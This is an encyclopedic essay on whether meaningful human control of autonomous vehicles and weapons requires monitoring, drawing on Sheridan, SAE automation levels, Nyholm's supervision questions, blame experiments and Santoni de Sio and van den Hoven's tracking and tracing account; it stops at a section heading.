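# Monitoring as a requirement for human control of autonomous vehicles and weapons

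## Monitoring a machine and being able to stop it

Autonomous vehicles and weapons can act for some time without a person directing each movement. Most still have someone who can stop them, such as a driver with a brake pedal, a technician in a test car, or an operator at the console of a missile battery. Human control over such a machine counts as *meaningful* when it is good enough for safety and for moral responsibility. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what that requires.

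Suppose an operator supervises an automated shuttle bus from a desk. She has a working stop button and her employer's permission to press it whenever she sees fit, but she is looking at her phone. If the shuttle drifts towards a cyclist, she has the power to prevent the collision but does not know that she needs to. Does meaningful human control require someone who watches the machine and judges when to step in, as well as someone with the power to step in? If so, should that be the person at the desk, the company that runs the bus or, less obviously, another machine?

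### Three functions

*Monitoring* is observing how a machine performs in order to find out whether it needs correcting. *Intervention judgement* is deciding, from what monitoring shows, whether and when to intervene. *Intervention* is stopping, overriding, taking over from or altering a machine that would otherwise carry on. A good driver does all three within a second or so, without noticing that they are separate steps. An organisation can divide them among several people. At a taxi company, for example, one employee reads the logs of last week's braking, a safety manager decides that the cars brake too late on wet roads, and somebody else withdraws them from service.

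Monitoring can be done in real time or through later review. Real-time monitoring means watching the machine as it acts, in time to change what it is doing. Review means examining its past performance in order to change, restrict or withdraw it later. Review comes too late to help a cyclist the machine has already hit, but it may do more than real-time monitoring to protect other cyclists in the future.

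Watching and the power to intervene vary independently, and both vehicles and weapons supply examples of all four combinations.

| | Able to intervene | Unable to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | A driver whose car steers itself, with her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel; a crew watching a ship's anti-missile gun that they can switch off | A passenger in a driverless taxi that has no controls for her; a launch crew following on a screen a missile that they cannot recall |
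| **Not watching** | The same driver reading a message; the same gun crew with their backs to the console | A passenger asleep in the driverless taxi; a launch crew that has fired the missile and driven away |

At least 30 countries have defences like the anti-missile gun, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Rocket and missile attacks may leave too little time for a person to respond to each one. People therefore set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, and monitor it so they can switch it off when circumstances change. Horowitz and Scharre also hold that people have effective control over "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall after launch, because trained operators understand the weapon's behaviour and limits. If they are right, understanding a weapon before launch can replace monitoring it afterwards. The argument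 looks strongest for weapons with a short flight and a predictable path.

If a machine acts too quickly, a person can be as unable to intervene as if it had no stop button. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for a human to correct, even if the driver sees everything.

### What a stop button is worth

Some rough arithmetic helps here. Suppose that the shuttle is about to cause a harm that its operator could still prevent. Suppose too (the figures are invented) that she has a 0.4 chance of noticing, a 0.8 chance of judging rightly that she should step in, a 0.7 chance of acting in time, and a control that works 99 times in 100. The chance that she prevents the harm is the product:

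0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.22

Replacing the button with a perfect one raises the product to 0.224, which prevents about two more harms in every thousand. Keeping the original button but raising the probability of noticing to 0.9 brings the product to about 0.50. Improving the other three factors could not achieve as much. Even with perfect judgement, speed and equipment, an operator who notices four times in ten would prevent only four harms in ten, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor.

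Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.8 is the chance that she judges correctly given that she has noticed, the 0.7 is the chance that she acts in time once she has done both, and the 0.99 is the chance that the control works given all of that. Changing one factor can therefore also change the next. Suppose the company fits an alarm that raises the chance of noticing to 0.9 but sounds late, so that the chance of acting in time falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The product is then about 0.21, slightly lower than without the alarm.

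The 0.4 is a guess, but not an unreasonable one, because people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The calculation also leaves out the harm from needless interventions, such as braking hard on a motorway for a shadow. It suggests that the power to intervene may prevent very little on its own, but not that monitoring always matters most. If the operator is attentive but the button fails half the time, the money is better spent on the button.

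### Gates and switches

Long before there were driverless taxis, engineers called the operator's job *supervisory control*. In the 1992 definition by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the loop of sensing and acting. The human may let the process run and check it from time to time, or may give an instruction and wait for the machine to carry it out and report back before giving the next. Because the definition requires information to flow back to the human in both cases, someone who has controls but receives no information is not a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

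Debates about weapons use cruder terms, which Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. A weapon with a human *in the loop* attacks only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* attacks by itself, but a person can abort the attack. That person still counts as on the loop if she falls asleep. A weapon with humans *out of the loop* attacks without any human action.

Baum and Laux think that the image of a person in or on a loop obscures more than it reveals, and they replace it with a causal test. A human is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process can produce no output without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process produces its output by default and she could step in to prevent, modify or override it. The difference can depend on a small design detail, such as whether a computer waits for her approval or gives her a limited time to object and then acts.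 Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between these two arrangements, although a well-known scale of automation that Sheridan helped to devise places them next to each other, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

Under the test, if the process needs a person's sign-off, the output depends on her, however routine the signing has become. If it doesn't, and she watches carefully but does nothing, she makes no causal difference to the output. The shuttle would have arrived in the same way had she been asleep. But she would have prevented a defective output, and Baum and Laux count this readiness as much of what effective oversight consists in. This is perhaps the best short argument for treating monitoring as separate from the power to intervene. Two operators can have the same button and the same record of never pressing it on a quiet night,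 but only the one who is watching is a safeguard against a defective output.

A switch can also work at different times. A human may watch the system live, or she may read daily logs or audit it weekly and correct its later behaviour. She may also set limits in advance, as a driver does when she adjusts the sensitivity of the emergency braking, knowing that she could never correct it in the moment. Correction happens in real time if it can come before the output takes effect, however long that takes. For example, someone who checks a batch of decisions overnight, before anyone acts on them, is correcting in real time.

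Baum and Laux define a human *overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor consciously and to intervene if necessary, and who is in a position to do both, so as to reduce risk substantially. This definition explicitly includes monitoring, so having a switch is not enough. Still, the operator with the phone is arguably "in a position" to monitor, since she is trained and seated at the screen. The wording does not settle whether control requires her to monitor or only to be able to.

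### Who has to watch the road

A car industry standard sorts driving automation into six levels according to the roles of the human and the system. The standard is ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to SAE J3016. Most arguments about monitoring concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed. The driver does the rest of the driving, including most of the watching for objects and events, and supervises the system's performance. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor."

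At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, and watches the road. Under this alert-based supervision, the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request to intervene. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A question-and-answer piece on the standard in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), explains that handing the wheel to a person in the middle of an emergency makes no sense, so the car has to manage the emergency first. The user must also respond to some failures without a request. The standard gives the example of a burst tyre, which the user can feel.

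At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop that the standard calls a "minimal risk condition", without requiring anyone on board to act. The standard even allows designers to prevent an occupant from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. Remote assistants may still help. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, has issued guidance on training and assessing these assistants and on designing their interfaces.

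The levels assign roles and do not describe how drivers behave. "Level 2" identifies who ought to be watching the road, and under the standard a driver who falls asleep still has that role, so the car remains Level 2. Watching the road is also a different job from monitoring the machine. A Level 4 car may detect a failed sensor and pull over, but if it misreads a scene while every component works, it may have no fault to detect. Somebody or something else would then have to discover that it drives badly.

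In private cars, the duty to monitor the driving is staying with the driver for now. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models. High cost, weak demand and slow regulation count against Level 3, as does the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. Carmakers are instead selling more capable Level 2 systems, some of them hands-free, which leave the driver responsible. European-style rules for these systems require the car to monitor the driver constantly.

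### Meaningful control and the responsibility gap

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons, where, according to Horowitz and Scharre, the British campaign group Article 36 used it first. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a British government promise that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so the promise alone ruled out almost nothing. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three elements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, and the weapon's effects. Second, a human must take a positive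 action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar case, in which a person in a room presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person is a perfect gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because no shot is fired without the press, but has no basis for judgement. Article 36's three elements, which it did not offer as a complete list, supply that basis before the attack, and none of them requires anyone to watch the weapon afterwards. Philosophers have since built a fuller account on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its behaviour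 lead back to a human who understands it.

One reason for wanting human control is the *responsibility gap*, which arises when a machine causes harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons in 2007. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar "accountability gap", in which a weapon that complies with the laws of war when it functions properly malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed the weapon, but the operator did not choose that target, and there may be no one to hold accountable for the error.

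Appointing a monitor to prevent harm closes the responsibility gap only if she can fairly be blamed when she fails. If the arrangement gave her only a 0.22 chance of preventing the harm, through no fault of her own, blaming her would be unfair and the gap would remain, even though preventing the harm was her job.

### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that meaningful control requires monitoring has stronger and weaker versions. In every version, giving an authorised person a working stop button is not enough for meaningful control.

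The strong version of the requirement is that a human must monitor the machine in real time. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts and campaigners, came close to this in 2014 when it asked that a commander be able to perceive and react to changes since an attack was planned, and have a means of suspending the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a person who throws a rock cannot call it back either, and that most weapons in history fail this standard, so failing it cannot be what is new about autonomy. A Level 3 car also fails the strong version while its user is reading instead of monitoring it.

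The moderate version requires an identified human or organisation to monitor the machine in some form and to have the duty to judge whether to intervene. An attentive driver meets this requirement, and so might a company that reviews its fleet's performance and withdraws cars that do badly. A counterexample would be a machine that is plainly under meaningful human control even though nobody has the job of finding out how it performs.

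The weak version requires only that something reliable monitor the machine, whether or not it is a person. A second computer that checks the first could be enough. The obvious objection is that this ensures safety at most, and that it is unclear why the resulting control would count as *human*.

A person can satisfy the strong version without satisfying the moderate or weak one. An operator in her sixth hour of watching a screen satisfies the strong version as worded but may fail the weak one, because she is no longer reliable. A passenger who happens to be watching the road also satisfies the strong version but fails the moderate one, because nobody gave her the duty to judge.

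## Nyholm's questions about who supervises a robot

People who argue for responsibility gaps usually picture the machine as acting on its own. Robert Sparrow held that it would be unfair to blame an autonomous weapon's programmers, who cannot predict what it will do, or its commanders, whose orders do not fully determine what it does. In 2015 Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin made a similar argument about cars, based on monitoring. They thought accidents would be so rare that nobody could fairly expect the people inside to pay enough attention to step in before one happens. They proposed that all users share the burden through a tax or compulsory insurance.

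The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that such arguments treat the machines as more independent than they are. He points out that unpredictability alone excuses nobody. If someone chooses to use a device that runs on a randomizing algorithm and that she knows is dangerous, she is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can neither predict nor control it. A gap in responsibility could arise only if the machine were an agent acting outside human authority. Nyholm thinks that automated cars and military robots are agents, but more dependent ones.

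### Agency under supervision

Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. The most basic kind pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings, like a simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, as a footballer does. *Supervised and deferential* agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches the agent and can stop it or take over. A *responsible* agent can understand criticism of its conduct and respond by defending or changing what it does. Nyholm credits an automated car with supervised but not responsible agency, because it heads for a destination, obeys traffic rules and always has some supervisor, but cannot discuss its reasons with anyone.

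Nyholm includes both watching and the power to intervene in this definition, without arguing that supervision needs both. He then observes that today's machines have somebody who fits it. This may be the person in the car, who can take over the driving, or the engineers who monitor the cars' performance and update them as needed. His supervisors thus include people who only review performance over time.

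Nyholm compares the car with a small child. If the child plays with its toys while a parent watches, the child is acting individually. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does so properly, they are acting together, even though the child does most of the raking. The raking is a collaboration because the parent set the goal. Watching cannot explain the difference, since the parent watches in both situations. A car never decides for itself to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set its goals about safety and traffic rules, so Nyholm classes its driving as a collaboration too.

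Responsibility then follows the hierarchy. In Nyholm's first numbered case, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only responsible agent of the two.

### Four supervised machines

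The other four cases concern machines. Nyholm based the two car cases on crashes in 2016. After a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car, Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible. After a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility.

| Nyholm's case | Who monitors | Who can intervene, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2. A person supervises the car she is travelling in | The person in the car, as it drives | The same person, by taking over or giving new instructions |
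| 3. A person travels in a car that its makers monitor | The designers and makers | The designers and makers, by regularly updating hardware and software |
| 4. Commanding officers set a military robot its goals | The officers, who judge whether it serves those goals | The officers, by ceasing to use it |
| 5. Designers adapt a military robot to its officers' wishes | The officers judge the robot, and the designers watch whether the officers are satisfied | The designers and engineers, by updating it |

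Nyholm holds the driver responsible in case 2, mainly the engineers in case 3, and the officers in case 4. In case 5, he thinks that officers and designers could all be responsible, and that the open question is who is most responsible.

Only the driver in case 2 can clearly stop a harm already under way. The engineers in case 3 may learn that the car misjudges buses and correct it for next time, as Google promised to do. Nyholm does not specify whether the officers in case 4 might withdraw their robot mid-mission or a month later. Supervision is divided further in case 5, where the designers pay attention to the officers' satisfaction and need not observe the robot at all. If the officers are content with a robot that treats civilians badly, this arrangement will not correct it.

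The driver in case 2 is assumed to be attentive, so the case supports a verdict about people who do supervise. It does not resolve Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's doubt that anyone could fairly expect such attention from the people in the car.

### The five questions

Nyholm does not try to settle how much responsibility each person bears. He offers five questions to ask about a car that is driving itself:

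1. Under whose supervision and control is it operating?
2. Who can start it, take it over or at least stop it at the moment?
3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is better placed to observe and monitor how it actually behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least on what he calls a "macro-level"?

Nyholm asks the same questions about military robots, except that they refer to preferences about how the robot functions and to its behaviour on the battlefield. In both settings he would also consider people's roles and, especially for cars, rights such as ownership.

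Who can stop a machine and who can monitor it are separate questions on this list, and they can have different answers. Suppose a soldier on a hill can see which vehicles an armed robot is approaching, while an operator twenty kilometres away has the only off switch and a poor video link. The soldier is better placed to monitor the robot, but only the operator can stop it. Unless they can talk to each other, neither can do much about a mistake.

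The monitoring question is also about who is well placed to watch, so the shuttle operator could be the right answer even if she was looking at her phone and nobody was monitoring the bus.

Nyholm presents the questions as a way to find out who is responsible, not as necessary conditions of control. He says they apply where people can update a machine and either already control it or can at least turn it off. He accepts that there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere and joined the fighting. Since Nyholm assumes some human control when he asks these questions, the answer "nobody is monitoring it" makes responsibility harder to place but does not by itself show that control is missing.

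An argument for a monitoring requirement would need a further premise, such as that no human can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does unless somebody monitors it. Meaningful control would then require monitoring if it requires a human who can fairly be held responsible. Nyholm never asserts this premise, and his example of the randomizing device counts against it, because the user seems just as responsible if she switches the device on and walks away. The example fits better with a premise about duty, perhaps that anyone who starts a dangerous machine must ensure that somebody monitors it wherever monitoring could prevent harm. The user who walks away would then be responsible partly because she left the device unmonitored.

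### Monitoring as an aspect of control

Nyholm's later work comes closer to making monitoring part of control itself. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) lists five aspects of having control over something: whether it follows one's values, wishes or instructions; whether one understands it; whether one can monitor it; what interventions one can make, and how precisely or easily; and whether one can change, update or stop it. The list separates monitoring from the two aspects that concern intervention.

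Nyholm's list does not make monitoring a requirement for control. He says that each aspect of control comes in degrees, that the list may be incomplete, and that different people may have different aspects. Someone who had every aspect in full, across a wide range of circumstances, would have maximum control. Someone who cannot monitor a machine has less control over it than she could have, but Nyholm sets no minimum below which control stops being meaningful. He also lists only the *ability* to monitor, which someone can have without using it.

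Nyholm also does not assume that more control is always better. The article, like his conference paper of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanoid Robots, and Old and New Control Problems*, is mainly about whether there is something wrong with wanting complete control over robots that resemble people, a concern that hardly applies to a shuttle bus.

Nyholm returned to his questions in a chapter on meaningful human control for Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024). He added a sixth question, about who can update the technology or request updates. He writes that the more the answers point to a single person or team, the more sense it makes to regard them as responsible. He also compares the list with the tracking and tracing conditions, saying that tracking resembles his question about preferences and tracing resembles his question about understanding.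 He does not match either condition with the questions about monitoring and stopping, but he does not remark on this or claim that the two conditions leave something out.

The same chapter describes a kind of responsibility gap that can exist before anything goes wrong. Somebody ought to take precautions against a risk of harm, but it is unclear who. A machine that nobody has the job of monitoring looks like a good example. Nyholm expects few people to volunteer to fill such gaps, because doing so can be burdensome.

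### Several people and no team

Roos de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises the possibility that one person can stop a car, another can update it, a third is best placed to monitor it, and its driving conforms to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm's questions would then identify four people but give no way to rank them. Nyholm had noticed this difficulty himself with privately owned cars, where the owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car gets there. De Jong adds that the owner and the manufacturer are not a team. Each has an arrangement with the car, but they need not share a goal or answer to the same superior.

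Armies have a partial remedy in command responsibility, under which a commander answers for what subordinates do. Drawing on work by the philosopher John Danaher, de Jong doubts that this carries over to cars. If the law made a carmaker's senior managers answer for every crash, people might find the blame excessive when nobody could have foreseen the crash. If the law spread the blame among everyone involved, the shares might not add up to a fitting total, and somebody would still have to work out who was responsible for what. The parts and software often come from loose networks of developers with no clear hierarchy, so it may be hard to say in advance who the commander is.

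Nyholm has conceded much of this. In his chapter for Placani and Broadhead, he describes both his own proposal and the tracking and tracing account as idealizations that may not apply smoothly to real cases. He gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. The safety driver was best placed to monitor and stop the car, but it was the engineers and the company who understood the system and could update it.

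Dividing the roles also creates a practical problem, because a monitor who cannot stop the car is useful only if she can reach someone who can stop it in time. A taxi company that employs both people can give them a radio link and a procedure. The owner of a private car and its manufacturer may have no such arrangement, so de Jong's objection is stronger against private cars than against fleets.

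### Instruments instead of partners

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that cars and robots have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with anybody. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two who happen to be walking side by side, because the first pair share an intention. Köhler thinks that Nyholm's best hope is Michael Bratman's account of such intentions. On that account, Anna and Ben share an intention to drive home if three things are true:

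- Each of them intends that *they* drive home.
- Each intends to do so because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

A car can do its job without sharing an intention with its passenger. It only needs the goal of reaching an address, while the passenger intends to use it to get home. Collaboration would still require a shared intention even though the passenger is in charge. Köhler follows Scott Shapiro, who treats collaboration under an authority as a shared activity in which one party's orders shape the other's plans.

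Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible when a driver supervises the car and when its makers monitor it. He explains those verdicts by the norms for using instruments, including instruments that are themselves agents, such as horses and police dogs. Someone who breeds and trains police dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure that a handler can control them, and warn buyers of the risks. The handler must know those risks and ensure that the dog does not hurt bystanders. Köhler thinks that the norms for designers and users of machines should be stricter, because they have more control over a machine than trainers and handlers have over a dog. It would be reckless to choose an armed robot for combat while knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out the task. If harm occurs even though the machine was reliable, the risk was low and everyone took due care,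 he calls it an accident. It is then right that nobody is responsible, so there is no responsibility gap.

Köhler seems right about shared intentions, since nothing in Nyholm's cases depends on the car having one. Nyholm's later chapter still describes humans and machines as teams but does not address the objection. The two philosophers agree about whom to blame but differ on the role of monitoring. For Nyholm, supervising the machine is part of working with it. On Köhler's view, monitoring would be one precaution among others, and how much a user had to do would depend on the danger. He does not list monitoring among his norms, but a handler could hardly keep an attack dog away from bystanders without watching it. The owner of a slow robot lawnmower in a fenced garden might have no duty to watch it.

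### Blame and felt responsibility

Nyholm bases his verdicts largely on what seems intuitive, so other people's judgments of similar cases are relevant. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymized conference abstract, reports two online experiments about a medical case. An AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated how responsible the system was, along with the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

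In the first experiment, each of 260 participants read one of three versions, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed little between the in-the-loop and on-the-loop versions, but changed a lot when the nurse was out of the loop. The standardized difference (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large) was above 1.39 for the nurse and above 0.73 for the staff and the board.

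Participants thus judged a nurse who could have stepped in much as they judged one who had to approve the decision. Baum and Laux consider these two roles different in kind, but the difference seems to have mattered little to participants. Being on the loop, however, combines watching with the power to intervene. To find out which attracts blame, the experimenters would have needed a nurse who could intervene but was not watching, or one who was watching but could not intervene. People may also expect more vigilance from a nurse than from the owner of a car.

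The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three arrangements and also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Meeting the conditions made no detectable difference to ratings of the nurse or the AI system, so better design may do little to protect the operator from blame. When the system failed the conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. The abstract calls this effect pronounced, but the reported sizes (a partial eta squared of 0.021 for the staff and 0.034 for the board) are fairly small by the usual benchmarks.

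Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. A sound announced each critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. One group could select any of the six, while for the other groups a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. The correct action was available in every round except the last, when every action crashed the drone so that all participants experienced a failure. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

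People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about why it happened. Cutting the options from six to two made no significant difference to felt responsibility. The single-option group chose faster and more accurately, as one would expect when the software had already picked the answer, but people with two options were no faster or more accurate than people with six. Faas and colleagues summarize the ratings of the AI and its developer as unchanged, although their own tests found that the one-option and six-option groups rated the AI differently.

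Participants all saw the same videos and were alerted mainly by the sound, so the experiment varied their power to intervene while keeping monitoring roughly constant. Those with only one option did not feel fully responsible, even though they were watching. No group had six options without watching, so the results do not show whether neglecting to monitor also lowers felt responsibility. The participants were also recruited online, with no real drone at stake. Feeling less responsible does not protect anyone from blame, and an overseer with a single button may still become the scapegoat, in what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

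Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice. They warn against offering a fake choice, such as one between a suitable action and an unsuitable one. Participants could always reject every action, but rejecting them all could not save the drone, and they did so in less than 2% of decisions.

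## The tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control

In asking who supervises a machine, Nyholm assumes that people already have some control over it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define that control. Their account has two conditions, and neither mentions monitoring. Researchers have since applied the account to cars, lorry convoys, surgical robots and smart homes, so a gap in it would matter.

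### Guidance control

The account grew out of the debate on free will. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for an action, even if the action had causes she did not choose. They called it *guidance control*, and it depends on the mechanism that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

The mechanism must be at least moderately responsive to reasons. This means that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the mechanism would lead the person to recognize that reason in a good range of circumstances and to act on it in some of them. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in need outside her door, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to go out. She lacks guidance control over staying indoors because no moral reason would get her to go outside.

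The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which requires her to have taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she chose a method she knew was random. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the mechanism is not her own because somebody else put it there.

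Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend this account from minds to machines. They treat a drone that a commander uses in an attack as part of the mechanism through which she acts. One can then ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether some human owns it.

### The tracking condition

To explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a viewer sees Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. He has, but rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final between the same players. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not *know* that he won. On Nozick's definition, a person S knows a proposition P if:

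1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third test, since she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. A machine can fail in a similar way. One image classifier seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies reliably, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

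The *tracking condition* applies this kind of test twice. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour would change with the relevant facts and with the relevant human moral reasons. If children were near a target, a system that met the condition would detect them and hold fire because the humans' reasons count against killing children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must respond "demonstrably and verifiably". They do not require perfection, and they hold that how reliable the system must be depends on its purpose.

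"System" here includes the human operators and their screens as well as the hardware. An attentive operator who would stop a bus for a child can therefore make the system responsive to reasons. So can a better sensor, and the condition doesn't favor either. The reasons may come from the operator, designers, lawmakers or anyone else with a proper say.

Control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, and it does what she wanted, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that she controlled it and is culpable.

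### The tracing condition

A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices when he crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this "tracing" his responsibility back to the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases with several people and a machine. In a split-second emergency, for example, airline pilots normally defer to a system that steers the plane away from a collision. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to. If he skips the check and the equipment later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If the fault lay in the design and he could not have found it, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

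The *tracing condition* requires at least one human among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

### A bus and a missile

Suppose the automated shuttle bus runs in a fenced lane that cyclists and pedestrians cannot enter. It keeps to the speed limit and stops if something blocks the lane. An engineer at the company knows what its sensors miss and accepts that she would have to answer for a crash. The operator at the desk is still looking at her phone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that separate lanes can keep a vehicle under meaningful human control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. The bus and its fence together respond to the reason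 for not hitting anyone, and the engineer satisfies the tracing condition, so the bus is under meaningful human control even though nobody is watching it.

Suppose a commander launches a missile that flies to a stretch of desert, searches for the signal of an air-defence radar and dives on the source. Nobody can recall it, and it cannot detect people. If a family had camped beside the radar, the missile would kill them, so on its own it fails to track a fact of great moral importance. The planning may make up for this. If the commander's staff would have found the family, and she would then have cancelled the launch, the operation as a whole responds to the family's presence. Mark Roorda argued along these lines that NATO's procedures for choosing targets could keep such weapons under control with no human involved at the moment of attack.

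Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the effect in space or time, but they doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the mission calls for closer human supervision, whether the general's staff could deactivate the weapon at once, and how well trained its operators or monitors, "if any", are. Saxon thus treats monitoring as something for the general to weigh in each case.

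A person can also watch attentively without having meaningful control. Suppose the bus leaves its fenced lane for ordinary traffic, and the operator puts her phone away and watches for the whole journey. She knows she will have to answer for a crash, but her training has left her wrongly believing that the bus recognizes cyclists in low sun. The programmers know about the fault but assume that accidents are the operator's responsibility. Nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

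On this account, monitoring is one of several ways to make a system respond to reasons, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

### Near and distant reasons

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extended the account to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. In a passage that Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes, a car steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway because she plans to go home, so that she can sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale from *proximal* reasons, which are simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, to *distal* reasons, which are more general and further away.

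In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) also ranks people on the scale, from the driver at the near end to society, with its values and norms, at the far end. Regulators and designers also exert influence from a distance.

Because a ranking does not determine whom a car should obey, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule, which Kozlovski (2025) reports in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive manually and her car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction for which she is not slowing down. The car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety.

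Here the car monitors Lucy and intervenes, which reverses the usual roles. On this account the intervention serves human control, because safety is a human reason even if Lucy is not acting on it. But suppose that a police officer is waving her past the obstruction and the car cannot read the gesture. The car would then be wrong to overrule her. Someone would have to discover this mistake before it happened to other drivers, and the rule does not make anyone responsible for doing so.

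Kozlovski's own objection concerns choices that reasons do not settle. In a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, for example, neither career need be better, and the two need not be equally good. Even a complete list of the relevant reasons would then not determine what to do. A rule that ranks every reason on a single scale may impose an order that does not exist. His military example is an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny. Software could assign a number to every consideration and calculate an answer, but the numbers would be more precise than the considerations allow.

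### Veluwenkamp on reasons and information

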